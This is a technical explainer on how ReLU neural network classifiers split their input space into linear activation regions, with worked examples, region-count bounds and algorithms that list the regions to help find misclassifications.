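# Splitting a neural network classifier into linear pieces to find where it misclassifies

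## How a ReLU classifier divides its input space

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A neural network classifier takes the input as a list of numbers and applies a sequence of simple arithmetic steps to compute one number per class, called the class score. It predicts the class with the highest score.

Many neural network classifiers divide the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides. Inside each region, the network is an ordinary linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In principle, someone could find where a network goes wrong by examining these regions separately. It is much less obvious whether this works better than running the network on more labelled examples, and the answer depends on details of how the regions arise.

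### Layers, units and the ReLU

A neural network classifier consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's preactivation. The unit then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the preactivation and passes the result on. The layers between the input and the class scores are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. The rest of this report concerns trained networks, whose weights and biases are fixed.

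The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its preactivation if that is positive and zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$. A ReLU is on (or active) when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, trace the function to a paper from 2000 and its use in neural networks to 2010, when it began to replace smooth S-shaped activation functions. Experiments had shown that the simpler function worked about as well.

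A network needs a nonlinear function such as the ReLU between its layers. Without one, each layer would compute an affine map, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A chain of affine maps is itself an affine map, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. The ReLU makes the network nonlinear overall, but for inputs that turn on the same units, the network still computes a single affine map.

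### From on/off states to a linear formula

An input's activation pattern is the list of on/off states of all the hidden units for that input, written as ones and zeros. An activation region, or region for short, is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

Take a network with $L$ hidden layers. Layer $k$ has a weight matrix $W^{(k)}$ and a bias vector $b^{(k)}$, and layer $L+1$ produces the class scores without a ReLU. Pick an input $x$ and note its pattern. For each hidden layer, put that layer's ones and zeros on the diagonal of a square matrix $D^{(k)}$, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by $D^{(k)}$ leaves the values of the on units alone and sets those of the off units to zero, which for this input is exactly what the ReLUs do. In the terms of Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, an off unit amounts to a row of zeros in the layer's matrix.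 So $D^{(k)}$ can stand in for the ReLUs, and the layers multiply out. Start with

$$V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}, \qquad a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$$

and for each further layer compute

$$V^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)} D^{(k)} V^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)} D^{(k)} a^{(k)} + b^{(k+1)}.$$

The preactivations in layer $k$ are then $V^{(k)}x + a^{(k)}$, and the local affine map $V^{(L+1)}x + a^{(L+1)}$ gives the class scores. The map's coefficients are the effective weights, the numbers by which the whole network multiplies the input in this region. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) point out in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that these weights can be computed in one ordinary run of the network on $x$, with a small overhead.

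The same quantities describe the region itself. An input $z$ has the same pattern as $x$ if every hidden unit is in the same state, so for unit $i$ of layer $k$

$$V^{(k)}_i z + a^{(k)}_i > 0 \ \text{ if the unit is on}, \qquad V^{(k)}_i z + a^{(k)}_i \le 0 \ \text{ if it is off}.$$

The inequalities are a valid test of the pattern, even though the formulas for the later layers already assume it. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show this layer by layer in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first layer's preactivations do not depend on any pattern, so their inequalities fix the first layer's states. Given those states, the formula for the second layer is correct, so its inequalities fix the second layer's states, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

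Each inequality holds on one side of a hyperplane in input space. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, so it is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A bounded region is a polytope. Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. For most lists of ones and zeros, the inequalities contradict one another, so no input produces that pattern.

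Within a region, the classifier predicts class $c$ wherever that class has the highest score. Since all the scores are affine there, this condition only adds more linear inequalities, and Croce and colleagues conclude that the part of a polytope assigned to class $c$ is again a polytope. This helps in finding misclassifications because the inputs in a region that receive a given label form a single convex set, described by explicit linear inequalities.

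### A network with four regions

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, so that the input space is the unit square. It has one hidden layer with two units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and a single score $s = 2h_1 - h_2 - 0.25$. The prediction is class A if $s$ is positive and class B otherwise. (One score is enough for two classes, because only the difference between the two class scores matters. Here $s$ is A's score minus B's.)

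Unit $h_1$ switches along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the diagonal from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right. Unit $h_2$ switches along the other diagonal, $x_1 = x_2$. The two lines cut the square into four triangles that meet at the centre.

| Pattern $(h_1, h_2)$ | Region | Triangle | Score in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | right | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2.25$ |
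| (1, 0) | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and $x_1 \le x_2$ | top | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.25$ |
| (0, 1) | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 > x_2$ | bottom | $-x_1 + x_2 - 0.25$ |
| (0, 0) | $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 \le x_2$ | left | $-0.25$ |

The scores follow from the recursion. The matrices are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^{(2)} = -0.25.$$

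With both units on, $D^{(1)}$ changes nothing, so the effective weights are $W^{(2)}W^{(1)} = (2-1,\ 2+1) = (1, 3)$ and the constant is $2\cdot(-1) - 0.25 = -2.25$. With $h_2$ off, $D^{(1)}$ zeroes the second row of $W^{(1)}$, and the effective weights become $(2, 2)$. We can check the first formula on the input $(0.8, 0.6)$, which lies in the right triangle. There $h_1 = 0.4$ and $h_2 = 0.2$, so $s = 0.8 - 0.2 - 0.25 = 0.35$, and the formula also gives $0.8 + 1.8 - 2.25 = 0.35$.

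The formulas must also agree where triangles meet. On the border between the top and right triangles, $x_1 = x_2$, and both formulas give $4x_1 - 2.25$. On the border between the right and bottom triangles, $x_2 = 1 - x_1$, and both give $0.75 - 2x_1$. The left triangle has a constant score of $-0.25$. The top formula gives the same value on their shared border, where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and the bottom formula does so on the border where $x_1 = x_2$.

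A ReLU switches on or off where its preactivation is zero, so at that boundary it contributes zero to the formulas on both sides. For example, the right formula minus the top formula is $-(x_1 - x_2)$, the contribution of $h_2$, which is the only unit that differs between them. This difference is zero where $x_1 = x_2$. Neighbouring pieces of a ReLU network must therefore agree on their shared boundary, so the network cannot represent a function with a jump.

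As the table shows, the score is constant in the left triangle. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) calls such a pattern, with an entire layer off, "trivial" because only biases reach the output. In the bottom triangle the score is always below $-0.25$. So the network assigns class B throughout the lower left half of the square, and the decision boundary, where the two classes tie, lies entirely in the other two triangles. The boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.125$ in the top triangle and $x_1 + 3x_2 = 2.25$ in the right one. The two lines meet in a visible kink at $(0.5625, 0.5625)$, on the border between the triangles.

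### Why later boundaries bend

Units in deeper layers can have kinked boundaries like this one. Suppose the network had a second hidden layer with a single unit, $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. This unit switches where $s = 0$, so its boundary is the kinked line just described. The line is straight inside each triangle, where $s$ is affine, and changes direction when it crosses into another triangle, where $s$ has a different affine formula. The line has no gap at the border because the two formulas agree there.

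In more than two dimensions, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the boundaries of later units "bent hyperplanes". They prove that, except for a negligible set of weights and biases, such a boundary coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers, so it can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. In a deep network, the boundary can be very crumpled. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, describe a five-layer network that separates photographs of Egyptian cats from photographs of tabbies. Its decision boundary is a single hyperplane in the last layer, but the four earlier layers fold it repeatedly in the space of images.

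A boundary can also miss a region. In the left and bottom triangles, $s$ is always negative, so $t$ never switches on. The boundary of $t$ cuts the top and right triangles each in two, which makes six regions in total, though three units could in principle form eight on/off patterns.

Sudjianto and colleagues have a slightly larger case. Their toy network also starts from two crossing lines, but the second layer has four units, and the square ends up in 22 regions. Where only one of the first-layer units is on, all four second-layer units depend on a single number, the output of that unit. In one such quadrant they switch on at 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, always in that order. A pattern with the last two on and the first two off is therefore impossible. The trading firm Jane Street, in an illustrated explanation on its blog, gives the count for a single layer of eight units over a plane: 37 patterns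 can occur out of 256. (Real networks have far too many regions to list by hand all the same.)

### When neighbouring regions share one function

Regions with different activation patterns can compute the same function. For example, the output $t$ of the enlarged network is zero wherever $s$ is zero or negative, which covers four of the six regions, each with its own pattern. A linear region is usually defined as a largest possible connected piece of input space on which the network computes one affine function. By that definition, the network has three linear regions instead of six.

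The merged piece is also no longer convex. The points $(0.1, 1)$ and $(1, 0.4)$ both belong to it, but their midpoint, $(0.55, 0.7)$, has $s = 0.25$ and lies outside it.

Hanin and Rolnick name two ways this happens. ReLUs can switch off a whole layer, as here, or the weights can happen to make the maps in two neighbouring regions the same. The second would happen in the original example if the weight on $h_2$ were 0 instead of $-1$, because crossing the boundary of $h_2$ would then change the activation pattern but not the map. There are never more linear regions than activation regions, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that the two counts are very similar for typical weights.

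Stargalla and colleagues find six definitions of "linear region" that do not agree, and they trace some confusion and a few small errors in earlier papers to the differences. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs and six hidden units that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$ has seven activation regions. Two of these are only half-lines along the horizontal axis, where a unit that tests $y$ and a unit that tests $-y$ are both off, so a definition that requires regions to have area gives five. Another definition, the smallest number of convex pieces that fit together properly, gives four. The remaining three definitions give three.

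The activation region is the convenient choice for finding mistakes because it is convex and can be identified by running the network once. However, activation regions depend on the network's architecture and weights as well as on the function it computes, so two networks that give identical outputs everywhere can have different regions. Any statistic about errors per region is therefore partly arbitrary.

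### Which components keep the property

Real classifiers contain more than weights and ReLUs. The derivation used only the facts that every step between ReLUs is affine and that a ReLU is affine once its state is known. The decomposition therefore still holds if the network includes other operations that are affine, or that become affine once their state is known.

A ReLU network with convolutional layers or skip connections is also affine on each piece of its input space. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which is equivalent to multiplying by an ordinary weight matrix with many entries equal or zero. A skip connection adds the output of an early layer to that of a later one, and the sum of two affine maps is affine. Huchette and colleagues note that extra units could carry the same values through the layers in between.

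A ReLU classifier with batch normalisation is piecewise linear only when the normalisation statistics are fixed. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values using a mean and a standard deviation. During training, these are computed from the current batch, so the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. After training, both are usually frozen, which makes batch normalisation a fixed affine map that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. They still affect where the regions lie. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) shows that the means translate the region boundaries and the standard deviations fold them, and that both concentrate the boundaries around the training data.

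Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of values, is affine once we fix which value is largest. The pattern then has to record this choice as well as the ones and zeros, and the region gets inequalities that compare the values in the group. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so that slope replaces the 0 on the diagonal of $D^{(k)}$. Hanin and Rolnick prove that regions are convex for any piecewise linear activation function.

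GELU and Swish, two popular smooth activation functions, look like a ReLU with the corner rounded off. Because they curve, a network that uses them has no region on which it is exactly affine. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, suggest "soft" polytopes for such networks, and Balestriero and colleagues mention a probabilistic extension of their theory. These may well be useful for interpretation, but they do not give sharp borders with an exact formula on each side, which the rest of the argument depends on.

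Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities. Softmax is a curved function, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted class and the decision boundary do not change, and the classifier can still be split into linear pieces. Softmax does prevent this split in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. There it sets the weights in an attention step, which averages information about the input. The weights and the information both vary with the input, and their product is not affine.

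*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) describes a transformer that reproduces a piecewise linear function exactly when it uses "hardmax" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring item. With softmax attention, the transformer can only approximate the function, though as closely as desired. An exact decomposition can therefore cover any ReLU blocks inside a softmax transformer, but not the whole transformer.

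### Failures and faults

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "cat". De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TopoMap*, call the wrong prediction a failure and the defect in the model that causes it a fault, which programmers would call a bug. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that these words change meaning between standards. In the standard it follows, "error" covers the human slip or bad system state that a fault reveals, whereas in machine learning an error is usually just a wrong prediction.

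A fault, in the programmer's sense, and a failure can each occur without the other. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a statistical model is not guaranteed to be perfectly accurate, so one wrong classification is not yet evidence of a bug. For example, some handwritten digits could be a 4 or a 9, and even the best possible classifier will get some of them wrong.

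Conversely, one fault can cause many failures. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) argue in *CAFD* that counting wrong predictions is a misleading way to compare testing methods, because hundreds of failures in a test set may come from the same fault. They estimate the number of faults by using a separate image network to extract features from the failing images, then clustering similar images. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set detects that fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

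That is a sensible working estimate, and the method's developers did inspect the clusters by eye. But the clusters only group similar failures, and nobody has yet identified the weight or training example that caused them. De Vita and colleagues avoid this problem by using a tool that deliberately changes how a model is built or trained, so they know the fault in advance.

To locate failures, a decomposition would have to identify a set of inputs within a region that the network assigns to class A but that should be assigned to class B. The geometry gives the region and the predicted class, but the correct class must come from labelled examples or from a specification, which states the right outputs for a whole set of inputs.

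Locating a fault is harder. It requires identifying something in the network or its training, such as a weight, a unit or a batch of mislabelled examples, and showing that changing it removes the failures. Regions are poorly suited to this because they do not have their own weights. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, stress that all the linear pieces share the same parameters and so cannot be independent.

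In the four-triangle network, an error in the constant $-0.25$ affects the formula of every region, although a small correction would change predictions only in the top and right triangles, near the decision boundary. If the weight $-1$ on $h_2$ is wrong, it distorts the score only in the right and bottom triangles, where $h_2$ is on, so the regions do narrow the search. If the bias of $h_2$ is wrong, correcting it moves the border between the triangles and changes the shape of the region where the failures turned up.

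## Counting and listing every region

Checking a classifier region by region requires a list of its regions. In the unit square, we could read that list off the two diagonals. For larger networks, a complete list is practical only if there are not too many regions and each one takes little work to find. Both conditions depend mainly on the number of inputs.

### One layer of units

With a single hidden layer, every unit switches along a flat hyperplane, so we only have to count the pieces into which $n$ hyperplanes cut a $d$-dimensional space. Suppose $n-1$ hyperplanes are in place and we add one more. The new hyperplane is itself a space of $d-1$ dimensions, and the old ones cut it into pieces. Each of these pieces lies inside one existing region and splits it in two. If $R(n,d)$ is the number of regions, then

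$$R(n,d) = R(n-1,d) + R(n-1,d-1).$$

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and working up from there gives

$$R(n,d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i},$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ of the $n$ hyperplanes. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit this formula to the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky. It is a maximum, which the network reaches exactly when the hyperplanes are in general position. Roughly, this means that no two are parallel and no more than $d$ of them meet at a point. Random weights almost always satisfy this.

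For 16 units in 5 dimensions, the sum is $1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1820 + 4368 = 6885$, out of 65,536 conceivable patterns. For eight units over a plane, it is $1 + 8 + 28 = 37$, the number in Jane Street's illustration.

When there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^n$, so every pattern occurs somewhere. This rules out a complete list for most image classifiers. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a single layer of 100 units has $2^{100}$ regions, or about $10^{30}$. When there are many more units than inputs, the count is roughly $n^d/d!$, which is manageable for two or three inputs but grows very quickly with $d$.

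### How depth can multiply regions

One cut made by the second layer can appear in several places in the input, because the first layer can fold the input space. For example, a first layer with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 can have two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$. The first output minus the second rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Both halves of the interval produce the same range of values, so a cut the second layer makes in that range appears twice in the input, once in each half.

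If the next layer applies the same fold, the interval has four pieces, and after $k$ layers it has $2^k$. Ten such layers use 20 units and make 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units can make at most 21.

Montúfar and colleagues fold along every input coordinate at once. For $L$ layers of $n$ units and $d$ inputs, with $n$ at least as large as $d$, they construct a network with at least

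$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{d} \right\rfloor^{d(L-1)} \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

regions, where $\lfloor n/d \rfloor$ is $n/d$ rounded down. Each layer except the last multiplies the count by $\lfloor n/d \rfloor^d$, and the last layer cuts up the folded space. For four layers of 16 units in 5 dimensions, this is $243^3 \times 6885$, or about 99 billion regions. If we put the same 64 units in a single layer, we get 8.3 million.

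Each layer can cut an existing region into at most 6,885 parts, so four layers can produce at most $6885^4$ regions, about $2 \times 10^{15}$.

The folded network's weights are carefully chosen, but Montúfar and colleagues point out that its regions have volume and so survive any small enough change in the weights. A network with random weights therefore has some chance of having at least as many regions, though they concede that the chance may be very small.

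### How many regions typical networks have

Hanin and Rolnick show that the chance is indeed small. They consider a network with random weights and biases and $N$ units in total, and bound the expected number of activation regions in a large enough cube of input space. Per unit of volume, the bound is

$$\frac{(T N)^d}{d!}$$

if there are at least as many units as inputs. The constant $T$ depends on how steep the preactivations are and how tightly the biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

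Along a line through input space, a new region starts wherever some unit's preactivation crosses zero. A preactivation can cross zero many times only if it swings up and down repeatedly, and either the swings are large or the bias falls in the narrow band where many small swings overlap. Random weights rarely produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick suspect that gradient-based training has difficulty learning them. So each preactivation crosses zero only a few times per unit of length, whichever layer it is in, and the number of regions along the line is roughly proportional to the number of units. In $d$ dimensions, the same reasoning gives a number of regions roughly proportional to the $d$-th power of the number of units.

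Training could in principle make $T$ much larger, so the theorem alone does not show how many regions trained networks have. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task where having many regions helps. For three layers of 32 units, the theory predicts $96^2/2 = 4608$ regions, and the networks started near that number. Training increased it by only a small constant factor, though the increase was larger when there were more points to memorise.

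Region counts from small trained networks support the same conclusion. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained networks to separate three clusters of points and listed every region. The table compares their average region counts for four layers of 16 units with the formula for one layer of 64 units and with the folded network of Montúfar and colleagues.

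| Inputs | Four layers of 16, measured | One layer of 64, formula | Four layers of 16, folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 2,081 | at least 36 million |
| 3 | 54,900 | 43,745 | at least 1.4 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | at least 42 billion |
| 5 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | at least 99 billion |

The trained networks have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of units, and a tiny fraction of the number that folding could produce. The count is less predictable in deeper networks. With one layer, every network has the same number of regions, whereas the counts for five-input networks with four layers had a standard deviation of about a million. Hanin and Rolnick had expected depth to affect this spread and not the average.

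The worst-case formulas are therefore too pessimistic for finding errors. But even the typical count grows like the $d$-th power of the number of units, and this growth limits the algorithms below.

### Searching from neighbour to neighbour

Starting in one region and repeatedly crossing into the next is a much better way to list the regions than testing whether the inequalities for each of the $2^N$ patterns have a solution. For 64 units, testing every pattern would take more than $10^{19}$ tests.

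Gaines and Bi use this kind of search. They adapted it from a 2022 workshop paper by Shaojie Xu and colleagues and added a record of which regions touch.

1. Run the network on any input and note its activation pattern. Put the pattern on a waiting list and on a list of known patterns.
2. Take a pattern from the waiting list and compute its inequalities, one per unit, with the recursion from the previous section.
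3. For each unit, solve a linear program (LP) to find out whether its inequality is a real side of the region or is redundant. An LP optimises a linear quantity under linear inequalities, and standard software solves it.
4. For each real side, flip that unit's bit. The result is the pattern of the region on the other side. If it is new, put it on both lists.
5. Stop when the waiting list is empty.

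For the LP, write $f_j(z) = V_j z + a_j$ for the preactivation of unit $j$ under the current pattern, and let $\sigma_j$ be $+1$ if the unit is on and $-1$ if it is off. The region, including its boundary, is the set where $\sigma_j f_j(z) \ge 0$ for every $j$. To test unit $i$, we solve

$$\text{minimise } \sigma_i f_i(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma_j f_j(z) \ge 0 \ \ (j \ne i), \qquad \sigma_i f_i(z) \ge -1.$$

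This minimization relaxes the $i$-th inequality by one to test whether a point can violate the original inequality while satisfying all the others. If the minimum is negative, such a point exists, so inequality $i$ forms a side of the region. If the minimum is zero or more, the other inequalities already imply inequality $i$.

Flipping a single bit is enough because only one unit's preactivation is zero at a typical point on a side. The others are nonzero there and continuous, so they keep their signs just across the side. The formulas for later layers change, so step 2 recomputes them for each pattern.

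### Six regions out of eight patterns

We can follow the search by hand if we add a third unit to the hidden layer of the example network, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$. Eight patterns are now possible on paper. But $h_3$ can be on only if $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5, and then $h_1$, which needs only $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, must be on as well. So the patterns 001 and 011 cannot occur, and six remain. (Three lines in general position would make seven regions. Here the lines of $h_1$ and $h_3$ are parallel.)

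We start with the input $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its coordinates add up to 1.4 and the first is larger, so the pattern is 110. The region is the part of the strip $1 \le x_1 + x_2 \le 1.5$ below the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. We add the four sides of the square to every LP but never flip them.

To test $h_1$, we minimise $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ while keeping the other inequalities. The minimum is $-1$, at the corner $(0,0)$, so $h_1$ is a real side and 010 is a neighbour. The other two tests also give negative minima, $-1$ for $h_2$ and $-0.5$ for $h_3$, so the waiting list becomes 010, 100 and 111.

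Next comes 010, the bottom triangle, where $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. To test $h_3$, we minimise $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$. It cannot go below 0.5, because $x_1 + x_2$ cannot exceed 1. The inequality is redundant, and the search never produces the impossible pattern 011. The whole run looks like this:

| Pattern taken | Neighbours across real sides | Redundant units | New patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 010, 100, 111 | none | 010, 100, 111 |
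| 010 | 110, 000 | $h_3$ | 000 |
| 100 | 000, 110, 101 | none | 101 |
| 111 | 101, 110 | $h_1$ | none |
| 000 | 100, 010 | $h_3$ | none |
| 101 | 111, 100 | $h_1$ | none |

The search solves 18 LPs, three for each of the six regions. Testing all eight patterns directly would have taken only eight LPs, so the search doesn't help for a network this small. It helps when only a tiny share of the possible patterns correspond to regions, as with 5 million regions out of $2^{64}$ patterns.

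Another way to avoid listing every pattern is to explore a tree of partial patterns, as Joyce and Verschelde (2025) do in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*. Once the first few bits contradict one another, as in "$h_1$ off, $h_3$ on" here, no choice of the remaining bits can make the pattern possible, so a program can drop the whole branch.

### Subdividing layer by layer

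The neighbour search handles all the layers at once. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the regions one layer at a time, as an earlier LP-based method by Robinson and colleagues (2019) did. AffineLens needs a bounded domain, such as a box, which is the first "parent" region. It processes each parent in the same way.

First, the program uses LPs to find which units of the next layer have a boundary that passes through the parent. It sets aside the other units, which cannot split the parent because each is either on or off throughout it. It then takes a known point in the parent, works out which subregion contains it, and crosses sides from there to find the other subregions, much as in the neighbour search. For each subregion, it also uses an LP to compute the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. This gives an input well inside the subregion and proves that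 the subregion is not empty. Each subregion then becomes a parent for the next layer, and the subregions of the last layer are the regions of the network.

For the example network with $t$ in a second layer and no $h_3$, the first round gives the four triangles. The second round splits only the top and right triangles, giving the six regions from the previous section.

Wei and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every region. Inside a parent, the earlier layers have a fixed pattern, so the boundaries of the next layer's units are hyperplanes. The parent is convex, so a straight segment between points in any two of its subregions stays inside it. Along the segment, each preactivation changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If the segment hits two hyperplanes at the same point, we move one endpoint slightly until it doesn't. The segment then passes through a chain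 of subregions, each sharing a side with the next.

Any subregion can thus be reached from any other by crossing sides, so a search that crosses every side visits them all. The same holds for every parent in every layer, so the final list is complete. The program also stops, because there are finitely many subregions and it never processes one twice.

Wei and colleagues counted regions in the box where every input lies between $-1$ and 1. For single layers, they found between a quarter and a little under half as many regions as the formula gives for the whole space. The table below lists their results for three and four inputs, ordered by total number of units.

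| Total units | Layers | 3 inputs | 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 × 16 | 318 | 852 |
| 32 | 1 × 32 | 1,864 | 10,663 |
| 32 | 2 × 16 | 1,077 | 11,937 |
| 48 | 3 × 16 | 3,505 | 58,589 |
| 64 | 1 × 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| 64 | 2 × 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| 64 | 4 × 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |
| 96 | 3 × 32 | 96,551 | 929,162 |
| 128 | 4 × 32 | 102,922 | 2,294,901 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that depth greatly increases the number of regions, but they kept the width fixed while adding layers, so their deeper networks also have more units. Among networks with the same number of units, such as the three rows with 64, depth makes no consistent difference. The single-layer network has the most regions with three inputs, and the two-layer network has the most with four. This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick, but Wei and colleagues report no spread for these figures, so small differences between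 rows may be due to chance.

Skip connections seem to increase the number of regions. Wei and colleagues trained networks on a two-dimensional problem with and without them. After 5,000 passes through the data, a network with four skip connections had 21,263 regions, while the same network without them had 7,026. In untrained random networks with six layers of five units, Joyce and Verschelde found that skip connections raised the average from 118 regions to 207. They suggest that a skip connection turns later boundaries towards directions in which they cut more of the existing regions, but they have not proved it. Hanin and Rolnick expected their bound to hold for networks with skip connections, but had not checked the details. An increase by a factor of two or three would not contradict the bound, since its constant $T$ could be larger for these networks.

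### Edges and patterns instead of regions

Two other exact methods avoid handling whole regions. One, by Arturs Berzins (2023), subdivides edges. A hyperplane cuts a bounded region only if the region has corners on both sides of it. This can be checked without an LP, by evaluating the new unit at the corners and comparing the signs. If the signs at the two ends of an edge are opposite, the unit's boundary crosses the edge, and interpolating between the ends gives the crossing point. Hanin and Rolnick used the same sign test on corners for their counts, adding the units one by one.

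An edge usually belongs to several regions, so splitting it once saves repeated work. Gaines and Bi describe Berzins's method as a more efficient way to compute the regions' boundaries than Marissa Masden's, which works from the on/off patterns. However, Berzins's method has to store all the corners, and their number grows quickly with dimension. A cube has 8 corners in 3 dimensions and 1,024 in 10.

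Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun (2024) list the activation patterns that can occur. According to Wei and colleagues, the main difference is that AffineLens also returns an explicit shape and an interior point for each region. This is a modest advantage for finding errors, because anyone with a pattern can compute its inequalities and affine map directly.

Balestriero and LeCun also examined the simplest alternative, which is to sample inputs at random and collect the activation patterns that appear. The computation needed to find small regions this way grows exponentially with the input dimension. Missing these regions hardly affects an estimate of the classifier's error rate, since a region that random inputs almost never hit contributes almost nothing to the error rate under the same distribution. But to prove that no input in the domain is misclassified, we have to check the small regions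 too.

Wei and colleagues report no running times and do not compare AffineLens with either method on the same network, so it is unclear which is fastest.

### What a full list costs

The neighbour search solves one LP per unit for every region. For the networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, 64 units × 5.03 million regions comes to about 320 million LPs. Gaines and Bi spread the work over 32 processors, and their largest networks took up to twelve hours.

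For AffineLens, Wei and colleagues derive a worst-case bound. With $L$ layers of $n$ units and $d$ inputs, the number of LPs grows at most like

$$L \, n^{dL+1}.$$

Each LP has $d+1$ variables and up to $Ln$ inequalities, plus those that describe the domain. For four layers of 16 units and five inputs, this expression is about $8 \times 10^{25}$, which is of very little use for typical networks. Like the worst-case region counts, it assumes that every layer cuts every region as finely as possible. The amount of computation is roughly proportional to the number of regions that actually exist.

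That number soon becomes too large. Gaines and Bi attempted complete lists for three networks trained on real data:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** They listed every region for the last three layers, with eight units each. The input to these layers was not the image but five numbers that an earlier layer had computed from it. The whole network classified 90% of test images correctly.
- **Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).** The part they examined had two layers of 64 units and ten inputs, again computed by earlier layers. They stopped after 8 million regions. This network's accuracy was 64%.
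- **California house prices.** This network predicts a price instead of a class, from eight inputs and a single layer of 128 units. They stopped at 8 million here too.

For the house-price network, the formula for one layer gives about 1.5 trillion regions, assuming the 128 hyperplanes are in general position in the eight-dimensional space. The search had therefore found roughly one region in 190,000, and a faster computer would not close that gap.

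Wei and colleagues report their largest counts for two networks: 2.3 million regions for one with four inputs and four layers of 32 units, and 2.1 million for one with five inputs and a single layer of 64 units. They say the main limits of their method are the rapid growth in the number of regions and the repeated LPs. Joyce and Verschelde give averages for networks with between 42 and 207 regions.

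Listing every region is therefore realistic for a classifier with about five inputs and at most a hundred or so units. Larger classifiers need a decomposition restricted to a line, a plane, a dataset or a few layers.

### Regions that the search misses

The completeness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but LP software works with rounded numbers and accepts small violations of the inequalities. It can therefore miss a very thin region or treat a redundant inequality as a real side. Gaines and Bi move the tested inequality outwards partly to reduce such errors. AffineLens requires the largest ball inside a region to have a radius above a small threshold, which avoids false regions but also discards real ones whose largest ball is too small.

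For a single layer, we can check the count against the formula, which gives the correct number. Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87 regions for 16 units with five inputs, where the formula gives 6,885. For three inputs they report 696.80 instead of 697, which is the average we would get if one run in five missed a single region. They do not explain the shortfall, but rounding is the likely cause. An error this small hardly affects the count, but a missed region could contain a misclassification, so a proof that uses the list to show that a classifier makes no mistakes could be wrong. For deeper networks there is no formula to compare with, so nobody would notice that a region was missing.

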